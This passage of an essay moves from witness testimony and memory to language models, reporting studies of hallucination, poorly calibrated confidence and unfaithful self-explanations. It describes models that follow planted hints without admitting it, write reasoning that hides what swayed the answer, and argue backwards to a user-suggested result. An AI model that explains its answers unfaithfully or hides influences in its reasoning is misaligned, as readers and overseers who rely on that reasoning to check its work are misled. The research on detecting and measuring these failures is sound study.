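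Coherence within one account is still some evidence if its parts have partly separate origins. A witness may remember a car's colour from seeing it and its broken exhaust from hearing it, so an error about one need not produce an error about the other. The more likely the second detail would have been to match the first even if the first had been wrong, the weaker the evidence from their match. A match with a phone record or receipt that the witness had never seen is much stronger evidence than a match with the rest of her story, because she could not have adjusted her account to fit it.

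### Limits on what coherence can establish

Even when each part of a story comes from an independent source, greater coherence does not guarantee that the story is more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that this holds for every measure of coherence, even when the stories being compared have equally reliable sources and the same prior probability of being wholly true.

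An invented example shows why. Two stories each contain three statements, and before anyone testifies we know the chance that a given number of them are false:

| | None false | One false | Two false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Story B | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

Three independent sources then each confirm one statement. If every report has a likelihood ratio of *L*, each false statement divides the weight of a possibility by *L*, because a source must have made a mistake. Writing a₀ for the chance that no statement is false, a₁ for the chance that one is, and so on, the probability that the whole story is true becomes:

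a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/*L* + a₂/*L*² + a₃/*L*³)

With weak sources (*L* = 2), Story A is 30% likely to be true and Story B 28%. With better sources (*L* = 10), Story A is 76% likely and Story B 79%. The order changes because the main alternative to Story A is that everything in it is false. Even weak sources are strong evidence against that, since all three would have to be wrong. Better sources make double and triple errors very unlikely, so single errors matter most, and Story A had a greater chance of containing one.

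A measure of coherence depends only on how the statements fit together, so it must rank the two stories the same way however reliable the sources are. Ranking A higher is wrong with the better sources, ranking B higher is wrong with the weaker ones, and ranking them equal is wrong with both. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that we can rank some pairs of stories by coherence but not others.

Erik Olsson proved a related result in *Against Coherence* (2005) for a simple case in which witnesses are independent, individually credible to some degree, and each either reliable or guessing. Even then, no measure of coherence that scores some sets of statements higher than others ensures that more coherent testimony is more probable, other things being equal.

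The two theorems show that no general rule lets a juror compare two stories by coherence alone, without knowing how reliable their sources are. This is consistent with agreement having raised Smith's probability of guilt from 50% to 90%. Both proofs also assume independent sources, which one person's story does not have, so coherence is an even weaker guide when there is only one witness.

### Witnesses who change their story

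Lawyers look for inconsistencies between a witness's accounts and use them to attack everything she says. In one study of mock trials, jurors who heard inconsistent testimony were less likely to convict. Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, tested whether such inconsistency is a sign of error. They had 77 students study 60 pictures and 150 students study 40 objects on a table, then recall as many as they could two or three times in a single session.

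| How the item appeared across the first two attempts | Correct, pictures | Correct, objects |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled both times | 91% | 87% |
| Recalled at first, then dropped | 73% | 63% |
| Added the second time | 72% | 69% |

Repeated items were more accurate than the others, though most of the inconsistent items were also correct. The likelihood ratio for repetition, calculated from the average number of items of each kind, is roughly 1.7 with the pictures and 1.5 with the objects. The students' late additions were about as accurate as the items they dropped, although lawyers are especially suspicious of details that a witness mentions for the first time in court.

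Stanley and Benjamin explain this by the cues that happen to be available at each attempt to remember. A weak memory may come back with one set of cues but not another, while a strong one comes back with both. Repetition is therefore useful evidence when a person searches her memory again, but less useful when she just repeats an earlier answer, as the Challenger students seem to have done when they gave the same wrong story at two late interviews.

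Omitting a detail is different from contradicting oneself, but the experiments did not examine contradictions separately. If a witness says that a car was red and later that it was blue, at most one answer is right. Lawyers want jurors to infer that she is also wrong about other things. Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell argued in a 2009 review that this inference is weak, because people can remember one part of an event badly and another part well.

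Stanley and Benjamin found that students with more inconsistent items were less accurate even about the items they repeated. The correlation across both experiments was -0.55, but it shrank to -0.25 when the researchers left out extreme cases. The smaller correlation explains only about 6% of the differences in accuracy between people. The link may arise because some people are more willing to report things they are unsure of, which produces both more errors and more changes.

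Witnesses to events also often change their accounts. In Gilbert and Fisher's study of filmed crimes, 98% of people added at least two details at a second interview. On average they repeated about 20 details, added 8 and dropped 9, and details of all three kinds were highly accurate. People with more inconsistencies were slightly less accurate about the rest, but the correlation (-0.15) was not statistically significant. A few changes are therefore little reason to doubt a witness, though an unusually large number is some reason for caution.

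### Whether a listener may trust by default

If listeners are this poor at judging accounts, it is unclear what justifies believing anyone. David Hume argued in 1748 that our only reason to trust testimony is our experience that reports usually match the facts. On his view, a listener treats a report like any other evidence and weighs it against how unlikely the reported event is.

Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe others. If trust came from experience, it should be weakest in children, but children trust most. They could hardly learn a language if they waited to check what adults told them. This shows that trust comes first in a person's development, though it does not by itself show that the trust is justified.

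In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady concludes that a listener is normally justified in believing a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. Nobody has personally checked enough reports to establish that testimony is generally reliable. Hume appeals to what people have observed, but he relies largely on what others say they have observed, so his argument assumes the reliability it is supposed to prove.

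Elizabeth Fricker accepts that nobody can check testimony as a whole, but she denies that listeners may simply trust. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she argues that a listener must assess whether this speaker is trustworthy on this occasion, meaning both sincere and competent on the subject. The listener may monitor the speaker quickly and largely without noticing, but must be alert enough that she would probably notice any signs of untrustworthiness. Coady also lets a listener reject a speaker who shows such signs, so he and Fricker disagree about whether the listener must be looking for them.

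Michaelian (2010), in *In Defence of Gullibility*, argues that people cannot do the monitoring Fricker asks of them. He relies on research on lie detection, including a review by Bond and DePaulo (2006) of experiments with more than 24,000 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, accepting 61% of true statements but recognising only 47% of lies. Michaelian reasons that if beliefs based on testimony are mostly reliable, this must be because most speakers are honest, and that listeners' monitoring contributes very little.

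The arithmetic supports him in ordinary conversation. Judges accepted 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so they were only about 1.15 times as likely to accept a truth as a lie. If 95% of statements are honest, a statement they accept has a 95.6% chance of being honest. A listener who believed everyone would be right 95% of the time, while one who relied on these judgments would be right only about 60% of the time.

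Defenders of monitoring can answer that these experiments test a narrow skill, because the judges watched strangers and could not ask questions or check facts. When Park and colleagues (2002) asked people how they had discovered real lies, most said they had learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Fricker also asks listeners to monitor competence, and an honestly mistaken witness shows no signs of lying. The studies by Gustafsson and colleagues and by Shaw are closer to that problem, and suggest that people judge sincere accounts a little better than chance at best. Michaelian's conclusion therefore seems to extend to honest mistakes when listeners have only the speaker's manner and words to go on.

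His argument is less helpful in court, because it depends on most statements being true, and trials concentrate on disputed points. If only half of the statements on those points are honest, a listener who trusts by default will be right half the time, and an impression of honesty raises the chance that a statement is honest to only about 53%. Jurors can do better by asking how the witness came to hold her belief. Her distance from the culprit, what she had read beforehand and how sure she was at a fair first lineup can all be much stronger evidence than her manner on the stand. Asking about these is still monitoring in Fricker's sense, but it requires information from outside the story.

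## Language models that give wrong answers fluently

Someone who asks a language model a question often has only the answer to go on, and it usually reads well whether or not it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. When they asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong.

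### Why wrong answers read as well as right ones

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It seldom makes spelling or grammar mistakes, because the rules recur as patterns throughout the collection. Birthdays follow no pattern, and an obscure person's birthday may appear only once or not at all. The model therefore has plenty of evidence about how to phrase a sentence about such a birthday, but little or none about which date to put in it.

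Even a well-calibrated model can give a wrong answer fluently. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it might reasonably give each day of the year a probability of about 1 in 365. To answer with a date, though, it has to pick one. The reader doesn't see the probabilities, and the sentence looks just like one about Einstein's birthday, which appears in many documents.

Kalai and colleagues prove that well-calibrated models will write some false statements after pretraining, even if every training document was accurate. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. If a model's probabilities are used to sort an even mixture of the two, the model will write false statements at a rate at least roughly twice the sorting error rate. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about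 the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training documents. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

A finished product doesn't have to make these errors. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent a birthday. The proof therefore doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave a date even though the researchers had asked for one only if it knew.

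### How training can make a model sound surer

After pretraining, developers train the model to give answers that people find useful. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters preferred. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model can therefore score better by sounding more confident, without becoming more accurate.

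Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest this as one cause of the overconfident explanations they studied, though they did not test it, and add that people also prefer longer explanations. They also suggest, again without testing it, that once a model has written an answer, the most probable next words are ones that support it. They compare this with people's tendency to exaggerate the merits of an option they have chosen.

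OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. This finding covers only one older model and concerns its probabilities rather than the words a user reads. Training after pretraining has also made models repeat fewer common misconceptions, so it can improve accuracy in some respects even if it harms calibration.

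Tests encourage guessing too. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target and penalise errors to match. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then earn 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point on average, so the model would do better to say it didn't know.

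### Hallucination or confabulation

Most people call these errors hallucinations, although a language model does not perceive anything. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, object that the term has come to cover failures with very different causes. They use "confabulation" for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random number the program uses to select words. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They exclude errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions it learned from its training text.

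"Confabulation" is a better word than "hallucination" in one respect, because it describes a false account rather than a false perception. But it means something different for models than for Schnider's patients. The retired psychiatrist kept insisting that she had patients to see. A model that repeated one false claim as steadily would not be confabulating by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, which requires the answer to vary.

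Patients and models also respond differently to questions they cannot answer. Confabulating patients did not make up answers about random dates, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays. The patients' false stories usually contain misplaced pieces of their own past experiences, which a model does not have.

Whether a model's errors count as confabulation also depends on which philosopher's definition one accepts. Michaelian's definition fits a model's wrong answers about obscure people's birthdays well, because the process that produces the dates is unreliable. Baysan's definition requires a failing in the person or the memory system, and it is unclear whether a model that makes errors after ordinary training on accurate text has such a failing.

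Requiring the answer to be wrong is a problem here as well, because the model's correct answers about sotorasib came from the same unstable process as its incorrect ones. A user who received a correct answer was lucky. Bernecker made the same point about a patient who happens to give his correct age.

### Measuring the spread of meanings

If chance determines which answer a model gives, asking again should produce different answers. Farquhar and colleagues used this to detect likely errors without knowing the right answer. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

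1. Put the same question to the model ten times, letting chance vary its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model judges whether two answers each imply the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together.
3. Calculate the entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

The full version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. A simpler version, which performs about as well, just counts the answers. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then:

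entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Σ means the sum over all the groups, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened. Six answers are 1932, three are 1934 and one is 1928. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

| Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All give 1932 | 0 |
| Five give 1932, five give 1934 | 0.69 |
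| Six give 1932, three give 1934, one gives 1928 | 0.90 |
| All give different years | 2.30 |

The method has to group answers by meaning. If it compared exact wordings, ten differently phrased answers would score 2.30 even if they all gave the same date, 1932.

The researchers tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic problems, using versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, it scored 0.79 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. An entropy measure that ignored meaning scored 0.69, and a method that had the model judge whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. These scores cover all errors, including consistent ones that semantic entropy was not designed to catch, so its score on arbitrary errors alone would probably be higher.

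For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and checked 150 claims, of which 45 were false. They turned each claim into several questions, had GPT-4 answer them, and measured how much the answers agreed. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The method can raise false alarms when it distinguishes too finely between answers. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different in meaning, and so flagged a correct answer about when a television service began.

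### Errors that every sample repeats

If the bridge opened in 1931 and the model gives 1932 all ten times, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible score, which wrongly suggests that the answer is dependable. Kalai and colleagues found a real case that comes close. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and it answered "2" or "3" every time.

The ten answers included only two different ones, so their entropy cannot exceed 0.69. That is lower than for the bridge question, where the ten answers included three different years and six of them might have been right. DeepSeek-V3 probably made the mistake because it receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and not letter by letter. Asking it again would not remove that source of error. A different model, DeepSeek-R1, solved the problem by spelling out the word first.

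More recent methods also look for disagreement. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as the mark of confabulation. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* compares the words in an answer with those in several new answers from the model, assuming that false content will look unusual. Such a check would miss an error that the model makes every time.

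*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* proposes semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use. It could help doctors by flagging unstable answers, but agreement between answers may not mean they are safe. Ten answers from one model are not independent, much like ten statements from one witness. If a medical misconception was common in the training text, all ten could repeat it.

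### How well a model's stated confidence tracks its errors

Most users ask a question once, so they have to rely on the wording of the answer to judge how certain the model is. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's ordinary wording reveals about its certainty in *Wrong with Confidence*. They put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download and run: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

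Across both versions, 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think", compared with 11.1% of right ones. A hedge was a useful warning because it was about 2.2 times as common in wrong answers, but three quarters of wrong answers had none. Unhedged wording was only about 1.2 times as common in right answers as in wrong ones, and 40% of unhedged answers were wrong. The wording had an overall discrimination score of 0.56.

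For about a third of the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the full questions. Yet they hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to full ones, and the difference could be due to chance. They stated their assumptions or pointed out that something was missing in only 6% of their answers to incomplete questions.

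These results have some weaknesses. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never received, and the two raters at first disagreed considerably about how confident the answers sounded. The questions were also difficult, so the error rates don't show how often these models are wrong in ordinary use.

Users can also ask a model to give its confidence as a percentage. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, stating their confidence from 0 to 100. The youngest writer had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult.

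Claude Fable 5 was the only model whose stated confidence was higher for correct matches, and the correlation was weak (0.12). The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, and close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. In the basic version of the task, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 88%.

DeepSeek V4's changing answers were a better warning than its percentages. In 42 sessions, it attributed the teenager's text to the 28-year-old 25 times, to the 45-year-old 13 times and to the teenager 4 times. The entropy of these answers is about 0.90, almost the same as in the bridge example. However, Lee varied the order of presentation between sessions, which may have caused some of the spread.

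GPT-5.6 Sol's results show why calibration and discrimination need separate measures. In the basic task, its average confidence of 64% almost matched its accuracy of 63%, but its confidence did not separate its correct matches from its incorrect ones. GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company, had been right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol also refused to assign labels in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer a writer's age from an anonymous sample.

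Lee used only three texts, all on one topic, and chose them because their style was misleading. Her study had no human comparison group, and the task may be hard for people too. It shows that a stated percentage can be uninformative, but not how often this happens with other questions.

### What readers make of the answers

Steyvers and colleagues compared how well models and readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. They had 122 people read answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its probabilities, which the readers did not see.

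| Model | Discrimination using the model's probabilities | Discrimination by readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about their likely errors, but their text conveyed little of it to readers. Readers of the multiple-choice answers also overestimated the models' accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging answers about it. These models are older, and newer ones may explain their answers differently.

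A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. Some readers saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations increased people's trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination between the two averaged 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

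Readers probably took length as a sign of knowledge, much as mock jurors trusted a witness more when she remembered what the robber had picked up. The extra text may also be wrong. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested language models on two technical tasks. Where causes were hard to observe, the models often took actions that worked but explained them wrongly, and the wrong explanations were just as coherent as the correct ones.

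Expressed uncertainty strongly affected trust in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Readers trusted answers least with "I am not sure", more with "I am somewhat sure" and most with "I am sure". But the researchers had shown each question with all three levels of certainty, whatever the model's probabilities were, so readers were relying on wording that was unrelated to accuracy.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also lead it to add errors to a correct answer. In one question, two carts collided and stuck together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then had the same velocity. When the researchers told it to express doubt, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

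Expressed uncertainty becomes useful when it matches the model's probabilities. The researchers reanalyzed the second experiment using only the ratings for which the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than readers of ordinary explanations. Because this was a reanalysis, the result is worth testing with a model that chooses its wording this way from the start.

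Better warnings did not improve the answers that readers chose themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The warnings helped them tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know the right answer either. Outside an experiment, a reader could use such a warning to decide which answers to look up.

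## Language models that explain how they reached an answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Most people learn this method at school, and it does give 95, but the model had used a different method.

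A self-explanation is a language model's statement of how or why it reached an answer. It is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. Researchers can test this more directly with models than with people because they can record every number a model computes, though working out what the numbers mean is hard.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two calculations that ran side by side inside the model. For this sum, they went roughly as follows:

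1. One calculation estimated the size of the answer. Something near 36 plus something near 60 comes to about 92.
2. The other worked out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.
3. The model combined the two results. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers also checked that such steps affect what the model writes. In another text, the model used the same 6 + 9 step to predict a year. When they replaced that step with 9 + 9, the last digit of the year changed from 5 to 8.

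The explanation was partly right, since the model did rely on 6 and 9 making a number that ends in 5. But the model said it had carried a 1 and added the tens, when it had estimated the total. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums internally without such examples. If so, the model described how people add, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own behaviour by naming a plausible cause.

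Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by manipulating these spirals, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm.

The Claude example is one sum done by a model that Anthropic has since replaced, so it cannot show how often self-explanations are wrong. Anthropic also warns that its tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short questions, and that some of the steps they show may be artefacts of the tools.

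### Why an explanation is a second computation

A language model computes each new token from all the text so far. When someone asks how it got 95, that text includes the sum, the answer and the new question, which is enough to produce the schoolbook explanation. The model can also draw on internal states it computed while working out the answer, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that a transcript cannot show whether a model's explanation drew on the process that produced its answer. If the explanation omits a factor known to have changed the answer, the computation behind the explanation may never have used that factor, or may have used it without naming it. An explanation that names the factor is also inconclusive, because the model may have picked it out of the conversation, as any reader could have.

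Eftekharizadeh gave small models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The models then completed a sentence about why they had chosen their answer.

| Model | Rise in answers that matched the expert's | Explanations that mentioned the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points | 0.43% |
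| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points | 6.43% |

The expert's opinion clearly changed the answers, but almost none of the explanations mentioned this influence. Qwen3-8B's explanations mentioned the expert more often when its answer did not follow the expert's suggestion (16.7%) than when it did (3.1%), so for this model a mention was a sign that the expert had not changed the answer. However, the explanations stopped after 48 tokens, and longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.

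Eftekharizadeh then looked inside the models for signs that the explanations drew on the hint. One test copied internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's predictions for the next word of the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. States from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting any state, whatever the expert had said, so the shift is little evidence that the explanation used the earlier states.

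In another test, a pattern in the model's internal state showed very accurately which option the expert had named. Altering the state along this pattern had little or no measurable effect on the predicted next word of the explanation in two of the three models, and a clear effect in the third. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole procedure with scrambled labels, the resulting pattern, which should have had nothing to do with the expert's choice, still produced 61% to 76% of that effect.

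Eftekharizadeh therefore proposes that researchers who claim an explanation uses a certain factor should repeat their procedure with the identity of that factor removed, and count only the effect beyond this comparison. None of the three methods in the study met this standard in the three models above. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met it on one measure, but the edits being compared differed in size. The design also could not separate the effect of which option the expert had named from the effect of whether the expert agreed with the answer.

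The model could have used the hint in a way that the tests missed, so these failures do not rule out that the hint influenced its explanations. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the evidence does not establish a connection. Comparisons like 0.194 against 0.189 show why researchers need this demanding standard.

### Planted hints

Most studies of faithfulness look only at what a model writes. Like Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, they use an influence that the researchers control:

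1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one.
3. Select the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert systematically changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention these cues. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two newer models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a reader who took length as a sign of openness would have been misled.

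Young repeated Chen's design with 498 questions and 12 models that anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

Young measured acknowledgement of the hint in two ways. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, Young first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

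| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

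The word search and the judge differ most on the professor's opinion. The models' reasoning nearly always mentioned that opinion, but much less often presented it as a reason for the answer. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then presents the choice as independent would pass the word search but could fail with the judge. The lower figure is more useful to a reader who wants to know why the model chose an answer.

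The rates also depend on the wording of the hints. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of them in Young's study, compared with 39% in Chen's. Young thinks the difference is probably due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Neither figure is therefore a general measure of DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness.

Some of the explanations that left out the hint may have been accurate, because the hint may not have caused the change in answer. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and an unstable answer might have changed after any small edit to the text.

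Testing models with wrong hints may also make them look more faithful than they usually are. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles, acknowledging harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps the model comments on a misleading hint because it conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, whereas a helpful one doesn't. In ordinary use, much of what influences a model is probably helpful.

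### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

Most of the models in these hint tests write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Eftekharizadeh's models gave their explanations afterwards. Reasoning written before the answer can help to produce it, because a model computes its answer partly from what it has already written, but an explanation written afterwards cannot.

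Researchers can test whether written reasoning affects a model's answer by changing the reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answers changed. Young reports that the effect varied widely from task to task. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning is changed, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

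Asking for reasons can also change how a model decides. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that models' accuracy changes when they have to explain their predictions. A chain of thought could therefore be faithful to the answer it accompanies but give little information about how the model answers when nobody asks for its reasons.

A language model can work backwards from a conclusion even when it writes its reasoning before its answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model could not calculate this cosine directly. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. The researchers traced its internal steps and found that it had got 0.8 from the suggested answer and the 5. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the internal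 steps matched the written ones, and the model kept to the correct value whatever the user suggested. A reader who could not check the cosine would have had little reason to trust one written explanation more than the other.

Many users see only the final answer, so they miss anything mentioned only in the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that the models had to select one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

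More recent models still leave hints out of their reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model was given 60 science questions that it could usually answer, along with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated the wrong answer outright, while complex hints gave a rule that the model had to work through to find it.

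All eleven models followed simple hints to some extent. The rate at which GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint was 38 percentage points higher than the rate at which it chose that answer when there was no hint. For gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B, the difference was only 3 points. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it nearly always acknowledged doing so in its reasoning.

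One explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. If a hint takes more than that to work out, the model has to write down the intermediate steps, where a reader can see them. The experiment does not establish this, because Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether a model ignored a complex hint because it could not solve it or because it was less inclined to use it. Models also often wrote out how they had used a hint that they could have solved without writing anything.

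The researchers also tested OLMo-3, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. After training on example answers, the model often reached the correct answer, noticed that it conflicted with the hint and wrote that it was deferring to the hint. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed fewer hints. But when it did follow one, it more often argued for the hinted answer and presented it as its own conclusion. Someone judging by coherence would probably have preferred the later version's reasoning, although the earlier version's was more faithful. This result comes from one family of models, and other training methods may have different effects.

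### Privileged access

A model could correctly explain how it reached an answer by using general knowledge about how such questions are usually answered. Philosophers call knowledge of oneself that others cannot get in the same way "privileged access". To show that a model has it, researchers have to compare the model's explanations with an outsider's, as Nisbett and Bellows did with people.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less demanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes something inside the model that helped cause the report. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It had no way of doing this, and the rest of its account was most likely also an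 imitation of how human writers describe their work.

Comșa and Shanahan's second example was more successful. They asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's choice of words is. When theKV setting was low, Gemini estimated this correctly, because its recent responses had been consistent and predictable. Comșa and Shanahan consider this a minimal case of introspection, since the setting affected the text and the text led to the estimate. At a high temperature, Gemini did not answer the same question accurately.

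Siyuan Song and colleagues objected in 2025 that this definition is too weak. Anyone who read Gemini's responses could make the same estimate, so the model had no advantage over an outsider. In a separate study, they asked language models about grammar and likely next words, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from another model with nearly the same knowledge. This tests privileged access well because a model can't succeed through general knowledge, but it covers only what models know about language.

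Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. On simple tasks, the first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's, which suggests that it used information the examples did not contain. But it might have made these predictions by working out its answer and then describing it, which would not require any information about why it would give that answer.

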